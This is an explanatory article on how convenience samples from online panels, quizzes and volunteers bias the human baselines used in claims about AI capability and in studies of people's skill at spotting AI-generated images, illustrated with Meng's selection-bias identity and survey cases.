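# Convenience samples as human baselines in claims about AI capability and AI detection

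## What is a human baseline, and where do its participants come from?

A human baseline is a group of people's score on a test, used for comparison with an AI system or a tool that detects AI-made content. Suppose a company writes a reasoning test and pays 500 people online to take it. They average 64%, the company's new model scores 80%, and the headline is that AI now reasons better than humans.

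The 64% is the human baseline, and it may accurately describe those 500 people. The headline, however, is a population-level claim, meaning a claim about how people in general perform. The people such a claim is about are its target population, for example all adults in one country, and this headline doesn't specify one. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for comparing AI systems with people, specifies adults with at least an upper secondary education. It calls for a demographically representative sample of them, given the same tasks, instructions and access to tools as the AI. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) instead calls for the population of the whole world. An average of 64% could be above the true average of one of these populations and below that of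 the other, so "human level" doesn't refer to a fixed score until someone specifies the target population.

Suppose the company meant all adults in one country. The textbook way to measure them is with a probability sample, such as a random draw from a national register of residents, in which every member of the target population had a known, non-zero chance of selection. *Probability and Nonprobability Samples in Surveys* (Bailey and Brick, 2024) explains that these known chances are the basis for inferences about the population. The company's 500 participants are a convenience sample, chosen because they were easy to reach, with no known chance of selection. The *Report of the AAPOR Task Force on Non-Probability Sampling* (Baker, Brick and colleagues, 2013), written for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, defines convenience sampling in much the same way but doesn't consider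 it further, because no theory supports generalizing from such a sample to a larger population.

Selection bias is how far a sample's expected score differs from the target population's because of who takes part. Unlike random sampling error, it does not shrink as the sample grows. If individual scores on the invented test have a standard deviation of 15 points, chance will rarely move the average of 500 people by much more than a point, or the average of 50,000 people by much more than a tenth of a point. A selection bias of five points would be the same size in both samples.

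In real surveys, the contrast between the two kinds of sample is less clear. In his half of the brief with Brick, Bailey points out that pollsters who contact people at random do not end up with a random sample, because many of those people never answer. In one poll by Pew, a well-regarded polling organisation, the share of young people was 10 percentage points too low and the share of people with postgraduate degrees was 12 points too high. Bailey argues that random contact still limits the bias, because the people keenest to respond can take part only if the pollster happens to contact them.

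### Four sources of participants

AI researchers seldom go to that trouble. They tend to use whoever is "easy to get", as Romero and colleagues put it, which in practice means one of four groups.

Opt-in panels are pools of people who signed up to take paid online studies. Panel companies typically recruit people as they browse the web, offer them rewards and ask them for a profile. Prolific, a panel that many academics use, says it recruits mainly through word of mouth and social media; in its early years it also handed out flyers on university campuses and paid members to bring in friends. It emails members about studies they are eligible for, lets researchers filter them by traits such as age or first language, and requires pay of at least £6 or $8 an hour. Its older rival, Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), was by far the dominant panel when Stewart, Chandler and Paolacci (2017) reviewed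 the field in *Crowdsourcing Samples in Cognitive Science*. MTurk closed permanently on 30 September 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026), but older studies still include its workers' scores.

Open-web volunteers found a test through search, news or social media and took it unpaid. Microsoft's "Real or Not" quiz, which shows players real and AI-generated images, is a typical case. Windows Central's *Microsoft wants you to get better at AI detection* reproduces a social media post that invited people to take the quiz and repost the invitation with their score. Players who reposted it passed the invitation to their own followers, who presumably resembled them.

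Other testers bring local people into a room. For *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark of puzzle games without instructions, members of the public came to a testing centre in San Francisco on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays and received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session. Its predecessor, *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), tested up to 34 people at a time in a conference room. Testing in person gives testers far more control over what participants do, but it limits participation to people who live nearby and have 90 minutes free.

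The last group is colleagues and experts. The human answers in *Spatial-IQ* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, came from employees on NVIDIA's in-house annotation team. *TasteVal* (2026), which measures skill at choosing AI experiments, used 24 researchers with direct experience of the subject, each of whom was paid to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. An expert baseline suits a claim about experts, but it is usually still a convenience sample. The 24 researchers, for example, were not drawn at random from the profession.

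Some researchers acknowledge that their human baseline is a convenience sample. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark of social behaviour in games, used 50 people from a Chinese crowdsourcing platform. It calls this "convenience sampling" and states that the scores do not estimate the social preferences of a population.

### From a population to a published score

Between the target population and the printed average lie four steps, and each can move the number.

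Testers start with the people they can reach. About 5% of American adults do not use the internet, according to a Pew figure cited by Bailey and Brick, so they cannot join an online panel. Researchers then narrow the pool further. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) recruited 424 people from a group of Prolific members with experience of testing AI models. It required fluent English, a desktop or laptop computer and an approval rate of at least 80% on earlier work, and it excluded people in Italy and Germany because some of the links did not work there. Each filter has a practical reason, but it can also shift the baseline, raising it if the people removed would have scored lower than those who remain and lowering it if they would have scored higher.

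People then choose whether to take part, and Baker and colleagues report that often fewer than one in ten of the panel members invited to a web survey complete it. (They use "selection bias" only for the difference between volunteers and non-volunteers, a narrower sense than the one used here.) People who enjoy puzzles have more reason to accept a puzzle test and probably do better at it. Low pay can have the opposite effect by putting off able people who earn more elsewhere. Studies on MTurk usually filled up first come, first served, and Stewart and colleagues found that the mix of personalities, ethnic groups and experience varied with the hour at which a task appeared. Small samples leaned towards the savviest workers, who used software and online forums to find jobs quickly.

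These regular participants have practice with common tests. Most MTurk workers were familiar with the cognitive reflection test, a short set of questions with tempting wrong answers. Experienced workers did better on it, but not on new questions with the same logic. A baseline from a well-known test can therefore be too high even if the participants reason no better than anyone else.

After recruitment, some participants drop out and the testers discard others. People who find a test hard have more reason to quit, which raises the average score. If the test has no fixed length, some participants can also count more than others. Kellogg Insight's *Are we any good at spotting AI fakes?* describes an image-detection experiment with more than 50,000 participants. Most judged at least seven images, some judged only one, and one person judged more than 500. If the testers pool all judgements into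 a single percentage, that person has more weight than 500 people who judged one image each.

Exclusion rules can depend on the score itself. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), a study of how people rely on AI advice, recruited doctors through Prolific for a diagnosis task and rejected the data of anyone whose initial accuracy was near the 25% expected from guessing, since such people might have lied about being doctors. The suspicion is reasonable, but removing the lowest scores raises the average. Suppose that 550 people finished the invented reasoning test, and that the company dropped 50 of them who averaged 25%. Dropping them would raise the average from about 60% to the published 64%. The higher figure is better if the 50 were bots or cheats, but it is too high if some were ordinary adults who found the questions baffling, because they belonged to the target population.

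A human baseline also depends on how hard participants tried. Stewart and colleagues cite a survey of MTurk workers in which nearly a third were not alone while they worked and a fifth said they were watching television. Distraction lowers scores, while bonuses for correct answers may raise them. Stewart and colleagues report that pay has little effect on the quality of most data, but that it can lead people to spend longer on tasks that need sustained effort, and so do better. Help from a search engine or a chatbot also raises scores. Bailey and Brick separate errors of representation, which concern who answers, from errors of measurement, which concern the quality of the answers. Distraction, bonuses and outside help affect measurement, so strictly speaking they are not forms of selection bias. Even a perfectly representative sample would give too low a figure for what people can do if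 the participants were bored.

Testers who worry about low effort sometimes correct for it when choosing which human score to report. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) had 20 people from Prolific attempt each problem. It attributed much of the spread in scores to effort, so it used the 80th percentile on each problem to represent "the average engaged human". On a pass-or-fail problem, that score is a pass if about five of the 20 participants pass. *TasteVal* uses the best expert attempt at each task. *ARC-AGI-3* ranks the people who completed a level by how few moves they needed and uses the middle one (the third of five, and also the third of four), excluding anyone who never completed the level. All three choices are defensible, and each gives a stronger human baseline than a plain average over everyone who tried. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting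 standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to justify a human summary figure that is neither the mean nor the measure they used for the model, and to disclose any feature of recruitment that was likely to bias the sample.

### Capability claims and detection claims

Human scores are used to support two kinds of headline claim, capability claims (an AI system scores above people on some task) and detection claims (people cannot tell AI-made content from human-made content). Detection claims usually compare people's scores with the score expected from guessing, which is 50% if half the items are AI-made.

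A baseline that is too low makes both headlines seem better supported than they are. In the invented reasoning test, the model leads by 16 points. If the target population would average 76%, the lead is 4 points, and if it would average 82%, the headline is false. In a detection study, such a baseline makes people seem worse at spotting fakes than they are. A baseline that is too high hides part of the model's lead in the reasoning test and, in a detection study, credits people in general with a skill that only the participants have.

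The "Real or Not" quiz shows how a claim about detection can become broader when it is reported. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025), in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, analysed about 287,000 judgements by more than 12,500 players and found that 62% were correct. PetaPixel's headline, *A Little Over 50% of People Can Recognize AI Images* (2025), generalises from quiz players to "people". It also presents a share of correct judgements as a share of people, which is a separate mistake. An accuracy of 62% could mean that every player did slightly better than a coin toss, or that 24% of the players never erred and the other 76% guessed.

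Detection scores are often close to the guessing rate, so a modest bias in the sample can substantially distort the margin over chance. The players scored 62%, which is 12 points better than chance if half of the images they saw were fake. If the general public would have scored 66%, its margin is 16 points, and the published figure understates it by a quarter. The 62% could just as easily be too high, since people who click on a quiz about spotting fakes may be unusually interested in the subject, and readers can't tell from the score alone which way it is off.

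## How large an error can self-selection cause?

*Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Xiao-Li Meng, 2018) derives a formula for how large selection bias would be under a given assumption about who took part. Meng wanted to know whether to trust a survey of 1% of a population with a 60% response rate more than a non-random dataset covering 80% of the population, so he needed one equation that included both the quality of a sample and its size.

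### Meng's identity

Each member of the target population has two values, R and G. R is 1 if the person took part and 0 if not. G is the score the person got, or would have got. The average of R across the population is f, the share who took part.

The participants' average score equals the population average of R × G, divided by f, because multiplying by R removes everyone who stayed away. Subtracting the population's average score gives the error:

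error = [(average of R × G) − (average of R) × (average of G)] / f

The expression in square brackets is the covariance of R and G, a measure of how far the two rise and fall together. A covariance equals the correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations. Since R is always 0 or 1, its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). Write ρ for the correlation and σ for the standard deviation of the scores, and the error becomes ρ × √(f(1 − f)) × σ / f, which simplifies to Meng's identity:

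**error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ**

The first factor, ρ, is the data defect correlation, which is the correlation across the target population between taking part and the quantity measured. It is positive if people who would score well are more likely to take part, and negative if they are less likely to. The second depends only on the share of the population in the sample, and is zero if everyone takes part and very large if hardly anyone does. The third, σ, is the spread of scores, which matters because self-selection could not cause any error if everyone would get the same score.

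The identity only rewrites the difference between two averages, so it holds however people came to take part, whether through a lottery draw or a quiz on social media, provided that the recorded scores are right.

### A quiz with 12,500 players

Suppose 12,500 people play an online quiz, about as many as played Microsoft's "Real or Not", and the target population is 250 million adults. Scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, and ρ is 0.002. The share taking part, f, is 0.00005, so √((1 − f)/f) is about 141.4.

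error = 0.002 × 141.4 × 15 ≈ 4.2 points

If all 250 million adults would average 60%, the players average 64.2%. The ordinary standard error, which accounts only for chance, is 15/√12,500, or about 0.13 points. A researcher who relied on it would publish a 95% confidence interval of roughly 64.0% to 64.5%, and the lower end of that interval would be 4 points above the true average.

A simple example shows how a correlation of 0.002 can do this. Suppose half the population scores 15 points above the average and the other half 15 points below. With ρ at 0.002, 64 of every million strong scorers play the quiz, compared with 36 of every million weak scorers. The correlation is tiny because almost everyone in both halves stays away, but strong scorers still outnumber weak ones among the players by 64 to 36.

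Population size also matters. In a simple random sample, chance alone typically produces a ρ of about 1/√N, where N is the population size. For 250 million people that is about 0.00006, so a ρ of 0.002 is about 32 times the typical chance value. In a town of 25,000 adults, the same ρ would be below the typical chance value.

The effective sample size is the size of a simple random sample that would give an equally accurate estimate. Meng's formula for it is approximately f/(1 − f) divided by ρ², which gives 12.5 for this quiz. The 12,500 players therefore estimate the average adult's performance about as accurately as 12 or 13 people picked at random. Survey reports often use the same term for a less strict measure devised by the statistician Leslie Kish. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) explains that Kish's version accounts for the variance that unequal weights add,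 but not for any remaining selection bias.

### Why more players do not help

A hundred times as many players would not reduce the error if the quiz simply spread further through the same channels. Suppose that 6,400 of every million strong scorers now play, and 3,600 of every million weak ones. The mix of players is the same as before, so their average is too, and the error stays at 4.2 points. The identity's second factor shrinks as f grows, which would cut the error to 0.4 points if ρ stayed at 0.002. But ρ rises tenfold, which offsets the reduction.

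| Players | Error from self-selection | Ordinary standard error | ρ | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,500 | 4.2 points | 0.13 points | 0.002 | 12.5 |
| 125,000 | 4.2 points | 0.04 points | 0.006 | 12.5 |
| 1,250,000 | 4.2 points | 0.01 points | 0.020 | 12.5 |

Extra players reduce the bias only if they differ from the earlier ones, for example because the quiz has begun reaching people who never follow technology news. Otherwise they only shrink the margin of error around a biased estimate, which makes people more confident in a wrong answer. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox.

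Small baselines have the same bias, but they are less misleading because their margins of error are wider. If the testers had recruited only 20 people through the same channels, the 95% margin of error would be about 7 points either way, wide enough to include the true average.

Election surveys show the same pattern, and their error can be measured once the votes are counted. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) examines the 2024 Cooperative Election Study, for which the polling company YouGov picked 60,000 people from its pool of respondents to resemble American adults. The number of respondents per state ranged from 85 in Vermont to 4,222 in Texas. For estimating Donald Trump's vote share, before any reweighting, the effective sample size was 12 in Vermont and 19 in Texas, and no state exceeded 22. The average ρ was −0.0044, meaning Trump voters were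 less likely to be in the survey. Some of that error came from including people who did not vote. Among confirmed voters ρ was −0.0030, compared with the −0.0045 that Meng had found for 2016. The invented quiz's effective sample size of 12.5 is therefore realistic, though near the low end of the range.

### Three surveys and a national count

COVID-19 vaccination is another rare case in which survey estimates can be checked, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the adults who had received a first dose. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, compared that count with estimates from three online surveys of American adults from January to May 2021.

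The largest survey, which Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi Group ran with Facebook, invited a random selection of active Facebook users and received about 250,000 responses a week. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey received about 75,000 per wave. The bureau picked households at random from its address file, but only from the about 81% for which it had an email address or mobile number. The Axios–Ipsos survey had only about 1,000 respondents per wave, from a panel that Ipsos recruits by drawing postal addresses at random. Ipsos gives tablets and internet access to members who have no connection at home.

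By mid-May, the Delphi–Facebook survey overestimated first-dose uptake by 17 percentage points and Household Pulse by 14, while Axios–Ipsos was off by 4.2 points. The CDC's count was imperfect, but even if it was wrong by 5%, the two large surveys were still at least 14 and 11 points too high. The Axios–Ipsos confidence intervals contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves. In April, the Delphi–Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly responses had an effective sample size of less than 10, even though the correlation between responding and being vaccinated (ρ) never rose much above 0.009.

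All three surveys began with some form of random selection and reweighted their respondents to resemble the population. These steps were not enough for Household Pulse, because people without listed contact details could not be invited and others could ignore their invitations. Axios–Ipsos did better mainly because it reached a more representative group of people. Its respondents matched the educational mix of American adults even before reweighting, whereas the Delphi–Facebook survey underrepresented people without a college degree by nearly 20 percentage points.

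*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports that a Facebook-based survey in India, typically with 25,000 respondents, overestimated vaccination by 37 percentage points on average. A carefully designed survey a tenth of that size also had a large error, overestimating vaccination by 14 points.

Reinhart and Tibshirani, who designed the American Facebook survey, replied to a draft of the Bradley study in *Big data, big problems* (2021). They accept that their survey overestimated vaccine uptake but object to ρ as a general measure of quality, partly because the identity assumes that every answer is correct. If some people misreport their vaccinations, a ρ calculated from the total error includes the misreporting as well as selection. The same applies to a human baseline if some participants were distracted or used a chatbot.

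Their other objection is that ρ concerns a single average, whereas the survey was designed to track trends and compare places. A bias that is similar everywhere does little harm to a ranking. Ranking the states by vaccination rate as accurately as the survey did would have taken a random sample of nearly 4,000 people on one of its worst dates, and 15,000 to 20,000 by the summer. Bradley and colleagues found that the survey's ranking of states agreed poorly with the CDC's in March but fairly well in May. The objection has force, but it does not apply to an average score used as a human baseline, which is the kind of figure for which an effective sample size of 10 is the right description.

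### Above or below the population?

For a test of skill, the sign of ρ depends on whether the things that draw people to the test also help them do well on it. Interest in the subject usually draws people and helps them do well. In February 2013, the Pew Research Center asked 1,041 randomly sampled adults 13 questions about the news and posted the same quiz on its website. The random sample averaged 8.5 correct answers, while more than 350,000 website visitors averaged 11.2 (Keeter, 2013, *Who Took the News IQ Quiz and How Did They Do?*). On a harder quiz that September, the random sample averaged 6.3 and more than 250,000 volunteers averaged 9.7 (Pew Research Center, 2013). The volunteers led by 21 percentage points in February and 26 in September.

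Education explains part of this. In the September quiz, 69% of the volunteers and 29% of the random sample had college degrees. But even among graduates, the volunteers averaged 10.1 and the random sample 8.1. Keeter suggests that people who know about politics are more willing to take a test on it. Volunteers could also have looked up answers, in which case selection doesn't explain the whole gap. The order of questions by difficulty differed much less between the groups than the average score did, as one would expect from Reinhart and Tibshirani's argument. In both quizzes, the questions that were hardest for the random sample were also hardest for the volunteers.

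Cheating is not a concern in a Danish study, because its scores date from decades before anyone chose to take part. Young men in Denmark must appear before a conscription board, where they take an intelligence test with a maximum score of 78. *The Danish Aging and Cognition (DanACo) cohort* (Grønkjær, Mortensen and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers invited 37,444 of these men to retake the test in late middle age. The 5,340 who came had averaged 46.6 in their youth, compared with 39.8 for those who did not.

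All the invited men had averaged about 40.8, so the participants' average was 5.8 points too high, or about half a standard deviation. By Meng's formulas, ρ was about 0.21 and the effective sample size about 4. This ρ is much larger than those of the surveys mainly because 14% of the target population took part, instead of a fraction of 1%. The result may not carry over directly to a ten-minute online quiz, because the men had to travel to a test centre and the researchers had deliberately included many with a psychiatric history. Still, the study measured self-selection on ability directly, and the bias was nearly twice as large, relative to the spread of scores, as in the invented quiz.

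Other influences on who takes part could lower the average. In Norway, Sokołowski, Pani and colleagues (2024), in *Participation and engagement in online cognitive testing*, invited 65,851 members of a general health study to take 13 cognitive tests at home, and about one in 12 did. University-educated people were overrepresented, which probably raised the scores, but so were people who reported memory problems and people who were not working, who presumably had more free time. People who worry about a skill have a reason to test it. Someone who has fallen for a fake photograph, for example, may want to practise spotting fakes. Nobody tested the Norwegians who declined, so the net effect on the average is unknown.

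Familiarity with computers probably raises average scores on most online tests, because people who have it are more likely to find the test and are quicker at taking it. *Heterogeneous Indicators of Cognitive Performance and Performance Variability Across the Lifespan*, which used volunteers from the website TestMyBrain, warns that its older participants may have been unusually capable and experienced with computers. Selection for confidence raises the average only if confident people perform better. The effect of selecting people who need money is harder to predict, because low pay can put off able people, but those who need a small fee include able students and carers.

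Volunteers from the same population can average above or below the population as a whole, depending on how they are recruited. Suppose that adults average 60% on an image-detection test, and that a tenth of them are keen photographers, who average 78%, while everyone else averages 58%. If the test spreads through photography forums until keen photographers make up 40% of the participants, the sample average is 66%. If a panel company pays people to take the test, but too little to attract any keen photographers, the sample average is 58%. The upward error is three times the downward one because the forums raise the photographers' share of the sample by 30 percentage points, while leaving out such a small group lowers it by only 10.

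The sign can also change between questions answered by the same participants. In the full 2024 election sample that Chooi studied, ρ was clearly negative for Trump's vote share but close to zero for Kamala Harris's. So a panel that gives an accurate baseline for arithmetic might give a poor one for spotting AI-generated faces.

### Why nobody can read ρ off the scores

Researchers cannot estimate ρ from the sample alone, because R equals 1 for every participant and a correlation with the scores requires R to vary. In each real case above where ρ is known, the information came from outside the sample: an election result, a count of vaccinations or old conscription records.

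Sometimes a past value of ρ can replace the unknown one. Chooi used the average ρ from the 2016 election survey to correct the 2024 figures, which cut the typical error in Trump's state vote shares from 13 percentage points to 5. The correction worked because the same survey had a similar bias in 2016, and Chooi warns that the next election may differ. A new reasoning benchmark or image quiz can't be corrected this way, because it has no earlier round in which the population's true score was known.

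The identity can show how much one must assume to claim that a sample's average is accurate. In the quiz with 12,500 players, the average is within one point of the population's only if ρ lies between about −0.0005 and 0.0005. If the population is again split into halves of strong and weak scorers, neither half can be more than 14% more likely to play than the other. That is a demanding condition for a quiz that people find through friends and technology news. If self-selection were as strong as among the Danish men, ρ would be about 0.0036 and the error nearly 8 points, but the players' scores would look just as precise.

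## Who takes part in online panels?

Nobody can detect selection bias from a baseline's scores alone, but researchers have sometimes asked an online panel and a probability sample the same questions.

Online panels recruit participants in two ways. On crowdsourcing platforms such as Prolific and the now-closed MTurk, members browse a list of studies and choose the ones they want. Commercial panels such as Lucid (now part of Cint) and Qualtrics Panels invite members to particular studies. These companies try to fill quotas, such as a set number of women over 65, and may use a "router" to steer willing members towards surveys they are likely to qualify for (Jerit and Barabas, 2023). They also buy participants from other suppliers, which bid on each study. Two studies run through the same company may therefore draw on different people, according to *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality,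 and political orientation* (Cohen, Lempert and colleagues, 2026).

### Education, age and income

In *Replication*, Tang, Birrell and Lerner (2022) make one of the most direct comparisons between online panels and a randomly recruited panel. In February 2022 they asked 30 questions about online privacy and security to 800 Americans on MTurk and two separate groups of 800 on Prolific. They balanced one Prolific group by gender only. For the other, they paid extra for Prolific's "representative sample" option, which matches participants to the US census on age, sex and ethnicity. The Pew Research Center had asked 4,272 members of its panel the same questions in June 2019. Pew recruits that panel at random and weights the answers to match the adult population, so its figures serve as the benchmark.

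| | US adults (Pew) | Prolific "representative" | Prolific gender-balanced | MTurk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 20% | 23% | 45% | 22% |
| Aged 65 or over | 20% | 12% | 2% | 2% |
| High school or less | 38% | 13% | 13% | 8% |
| College degree | 30% | 53% | 52% | 66% |
| Use Twitter | 23% | 59% | 64% | 89% |

All three online samples had too many graduates and far too few people whose education ended at high school. Their participants also used more social media. Tang and colleagues suggest that some may have claimed to use Twitter because they feared the survey would otherwise exclude them. Growth in Twitter use between the two surveys does not explain the gap, because Pew still put it at 23% in 2021.

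The Prolific figures come from an unusual period. In July 2021 a blogger with an audience of mostly young women recommended the site as a way to earn money, and Cohen and colleagues note that this distorted the pool. In early 2022, women still outnumbered men by more than two to one among Prolific's American members. The gender quota in the Tang study corrected that imbalance but did not control for age, which may be partly why 45% of the group were under 30. Prolific's membership may have changed since.

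The information on income and employment is older and concerns MTurk. Snowberg and Yariv (2021), in *Testing the Waters*, compared MTurk workers with almost all the undergraduates at one university and with a representative sample of Americans. Among the workers, 32% had incomes below $20,000, compared with 17% of the representative sample, and 2% were retired, compared with 18%. Stewart and colleagues also describe American MTurk workers as better educated than the population but poorer and more often out of work or underemployed.

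Half of the MTurk workers in Snowberg and Yariv's study had at least a bachelor's degree. Pew's weighted figure for all adults is 30%, so the gap between MTurk workers and other Americans was probably about 20 points. Comparing the workers with the study's own representative sample, in which 47% had a degree, makes the gap look like only 3 points.

Panels also lean left. Cohen and colleagues recruited 1,758 Americans from six platforms in 2021 and compared them with respondents to the 2020 American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. Participants from all six platforms were at least somewhat more likely to identify as Democrats. Those from the three crowdsourcing platforms were also more liberal, while those from the commercial panels did not clearly differ from the population in ideology.

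Politics probably has little effect on a reasoning score, but some other traits might. Stewart and colleagues report that MTurk workers scored higher than other commonly used samples on "need for cognition", a measure of how much people enjoy demanding thought. Country matters too if the claim is about humanity in general. MTurk's workers were mostly American and Indian, and Prolific had a larger European membership.

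### A few thousand regulars

Amazon reported more than 500,000 registered workers on MTurk, but the average laboratory was drawing its participants from a pool of only about 7,300. Stewart and colleagues estimated this with capture–recapture analysis, which ecologists use to count animals. If two laboratories independently test 1,000 workers each and 137 people appear in both samples, the first laboratory's participants make up 13.7% of the second sample. They are presumably also about 13.7% of the whole pool, which would then contain about 7,300 people. This simple calculation underestimates the pool if some workers are much more active than others, because the active ones are more likely to appear in both samples. The real analysis used data from seven laboratories around the world and found substantial overlap between the people they reached.

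The median worker reported taking part in about 160 academic studies in the previous month, or more than five a day. New workers replaced about half of the pool every seven months. However, some workers stayed for years, and a small group supplied a large share of all the answers, so a typical sample contained fewer newcomers than the turnover rate suggests. Many of the same people could therefore have taken several benchmarks, so ten benchmarks with 500 MTurk workers each were not ten independent measurements of human ability.

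These figures date from 2017 or earlier and concern only MTurk. Prolific's members seem to be less experienced. In *Data quality in online human-subjects research* (Douglas, Ewell and Brauer, 2023), they reported taking fewer surveys in the past year than MTurk workers did. But any panel that lets members take as many studies as they like will tend to accumulate regulars.

Regular participants have an advantage on familiar questions. In the best-known item on the cognitive reflection test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and participants have to give the price of the ball. The tempting answer is 10 cents, but the correct one is 5 cents. People who have seen the question before can remember the answer instead of having to notice that 10 cents is wrong, which explains the advantage that experienced MTurk workers had on the test.

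New questions prevent that kind of recall but don't remove every effect of practice. Stewart and colleagues report that performance on common cognitive psychology tasks improved with repeated exposure. In a series of economic games on MTurk, workers' intuitive choices moved from cooperation towards the strategy that game theory recommends. Workers also became so used to attention checks (questions that test whether someone is reading) that they passed them more often than university students did. A high pass rate therefore partly reflects experience and does not show that the participants resemble the public.

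### Do panel members score higher than other people?

Demographic gaps matter to a human baseline only if they are connected with the score, so a better test is to give panel members and a probability sample the same questions. Eight of the questions in the study by Tang and colleagues had a correct answer, for example what "https" at the start of a web address means. These are the average results over the eight questions:

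| | Correct | Incorrect | "Not sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults (Pew) | 46% | 17% | 38% |
| Prolific "representative" | 67% | 16% | 18% |
| Prolific gender-balanced | 69% | 13% | 18% |
| MTurk | 43% | 41% | 15% |

The "representative" Prolific sample scored 21 points higher than the population. More guessing could explain only a small part of this gap. The Prolific members chose "not sure" 20 points less often, and each question had at least four other options, so blind guessing would have added about 5 points of correct answers and 15 of incorrect ones. Yet they gave no more incorrect answers than Pew's participants.

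Other explanations are harder to exclude. Pew ran its survey nearly three years earlier, and Americans may have learned something about online privacy in between. Some Prolific members may also have looked up the answers. Still, people who spend their spare time on a survey website are likely to know about privacy and security, so much of the gap probably reflects who joins Prolific. The gap may be smaller for subjects unrelated to the internet.

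The MTurk workers' average was 2 points below the population's, and it was that close only because large errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The workers were 36 points below the population on where people might encounter phishing scams and 36 points above it on which two companies Facebook owns. They seldom chose "not sure", and when they picked an answer they were right only about half the time, compared with nearly three-quarters of the time for Pew's participants.

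Careless or automated answers probably explain much of that pattern. When the survey asked people to define digital privacy in their own words, 39% of the MTurk responses were nonsensical, irrelevant or apparently copied. An earlier study, using data from 2013 to 2017, found MTurk generally representative on privacy and security among people under 50 or with some college education. Tang and colleagues could not reproduce that result. The decline continued. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) flagged 84% of a small MTurk sample for using language models, compared with 8% on Prolific.

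Cohen and colleagues measured ability more directly by giving participants from six platforms the same tests of vocabulary, memory for pairs of items, speed at matching symbols to digits, and sustained attention. Three were crowdsourcing platforms: MTurk, a filtered version of MTurk run by the company CloudResearch, and Prolific. The other three were the commercial panels Lucid, Prime Panels and Qualtrics Panels.

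Among people of the same age and education, those from commercial panels scored 11 percentage points lower than those from crowdsourced samples on vocabulary and 7 points lower on memory. They also matched about seven fewer symbols and did worse on sustained attention. The reported test statistics imply that each gap was at least about half a standard deviation, roughly the size of the self-selection effect among the Danish men. If scores on the invented reasoning test differed as much between panels as vocabulary scores did, the choice of panel alone could account for two-thirds of the model's 16-point lead.

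No probability sample took these tests, so it isn't clear which kind of panel is closer to the truth. The only comparison group for ability was unpaid volunteers on the website TestMyBrain, who outscored all six platforms on vocabulary and memory but had also selected themselves. Still, the averages for the two kinds of panel are half a standard deviation apart, so at least one must differ from the true average for Americans of that age and education by a quarter of a standard deviation or more. On the vocabulary test, that is an error of at least 5 points.

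Members of the commercial panels may have scored lower because they were less able or because they were less motivated, and Cohen and colleagues say that their data cannot separate the two. If the members were trying, their scores may be closer to those of ordinary adults, in which case a baseline from the crowdsourced samples would overstate how well ordinary adults do. If they were not trying, their scores understate what they can do.

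There is some evidence that crowdworkers, at least older ones, are an able group. Cohen and colleagues cite a study by Ogletree and Katz in which older MTurk workers did better on analogies and verbal fluency than older adults recruited for a traditional long-term study. This is weaker evidence than the Pew comparison because it covers only one age group and the traditional participants had also agreed to take part in research.

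### Why psychologists trust these panels

Many psychologists would consider this view too pessimistic, since results from online panels usually agree with results from other samples. Stewart and colleagues cite a political science comparison in which 32 of 39 findings from a high-quality probability sample, including findings of no effect, also appeared on MTurk. Snowberg and Yariv found that correlations between behaviours were similar among students, MTurk workers and the representative sample.

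Those results concern relationships within a sample, but a human baseline is an average. A bias that affects everyone equally shifts an average by its full amount, though it does little harm to comparisons such as the ranking of states by vaccination rate.

The Cohen study found that on all six platforms, older people had larger vocabularies and were slower at matching symbols, as earlier research would predict. A researcher studying ageing could have used any of the six and reached the same conclusion on those two tests. But average vocabulary scores differed between platforms, so a company estimating the average American's score would have got a different answer depending on which platform it used.

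Students have the same limitation. According to Snowberg and Yariv, student behaviour "offers bounds" on behaviour in other populations. A bound can be useful for testing an economic theory, but it is not an estimate of the average. In some cases it can still support a claim about AI. If there were good evidence that students at a selective university outscore the public on a certain test, then a model that beats the students would also beat the public's average. This conclusion would not follow if the students' ability relative to the public were unknown.

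### What a "representative sample" option does

Researchers who know about these problems often buy a sample that the platform calls representative. Prolific reserves places by age group, sex and ethnicity in proportion to the census, and members who fit can take them. This is quota sampling from people who have already joined the platform. The American Association for Public Opinion Research advises that "claims of 'representativeness' should be avoided" for volunteer online panels (quoted in Langer, 2026).

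Even with quotas, people choose whether to join the panel and which studies to take. *Beyond loot boxes*, a study of gambling-like features in video games, used a British sample of this kind. It explains that members check their accounts when it suits them and see the studies open to them, so researchers cannot calculate a normal response rate. It also argues that the researchers' lack of control over who was selected reduced the potential for selection bias. This stops researchers from picking the participants they want, but the sample can still be biased because participants choose their studies.

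Setting quotas for some traits can leave the others as unbalanced as before. *Are we measuring loneliness in the same way in men and women* requested a British sample that was nationally representative in age and gender, and 289 of the 498 participants (58%) had at least a bachelor's degree. In the American study by Tang and colleagues, the representative option raised the share of people aged 65 or over from 2% to 12%, compared with 20% in the population, and barely changed the mix of education levels.

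Using the representative sample also made little difference to the scores. It took 49 hours to collect and cost $2,784, compared with two and a half hours and $1,600 for the gender-balanced sample. On the eight knowledge questions, the gender-balanced group scored nearly 24 points above the population and the representative group about 21, so the extra quotas removed only about a tenth of the error. Nearly all of that improvement came from one question about private browsing.

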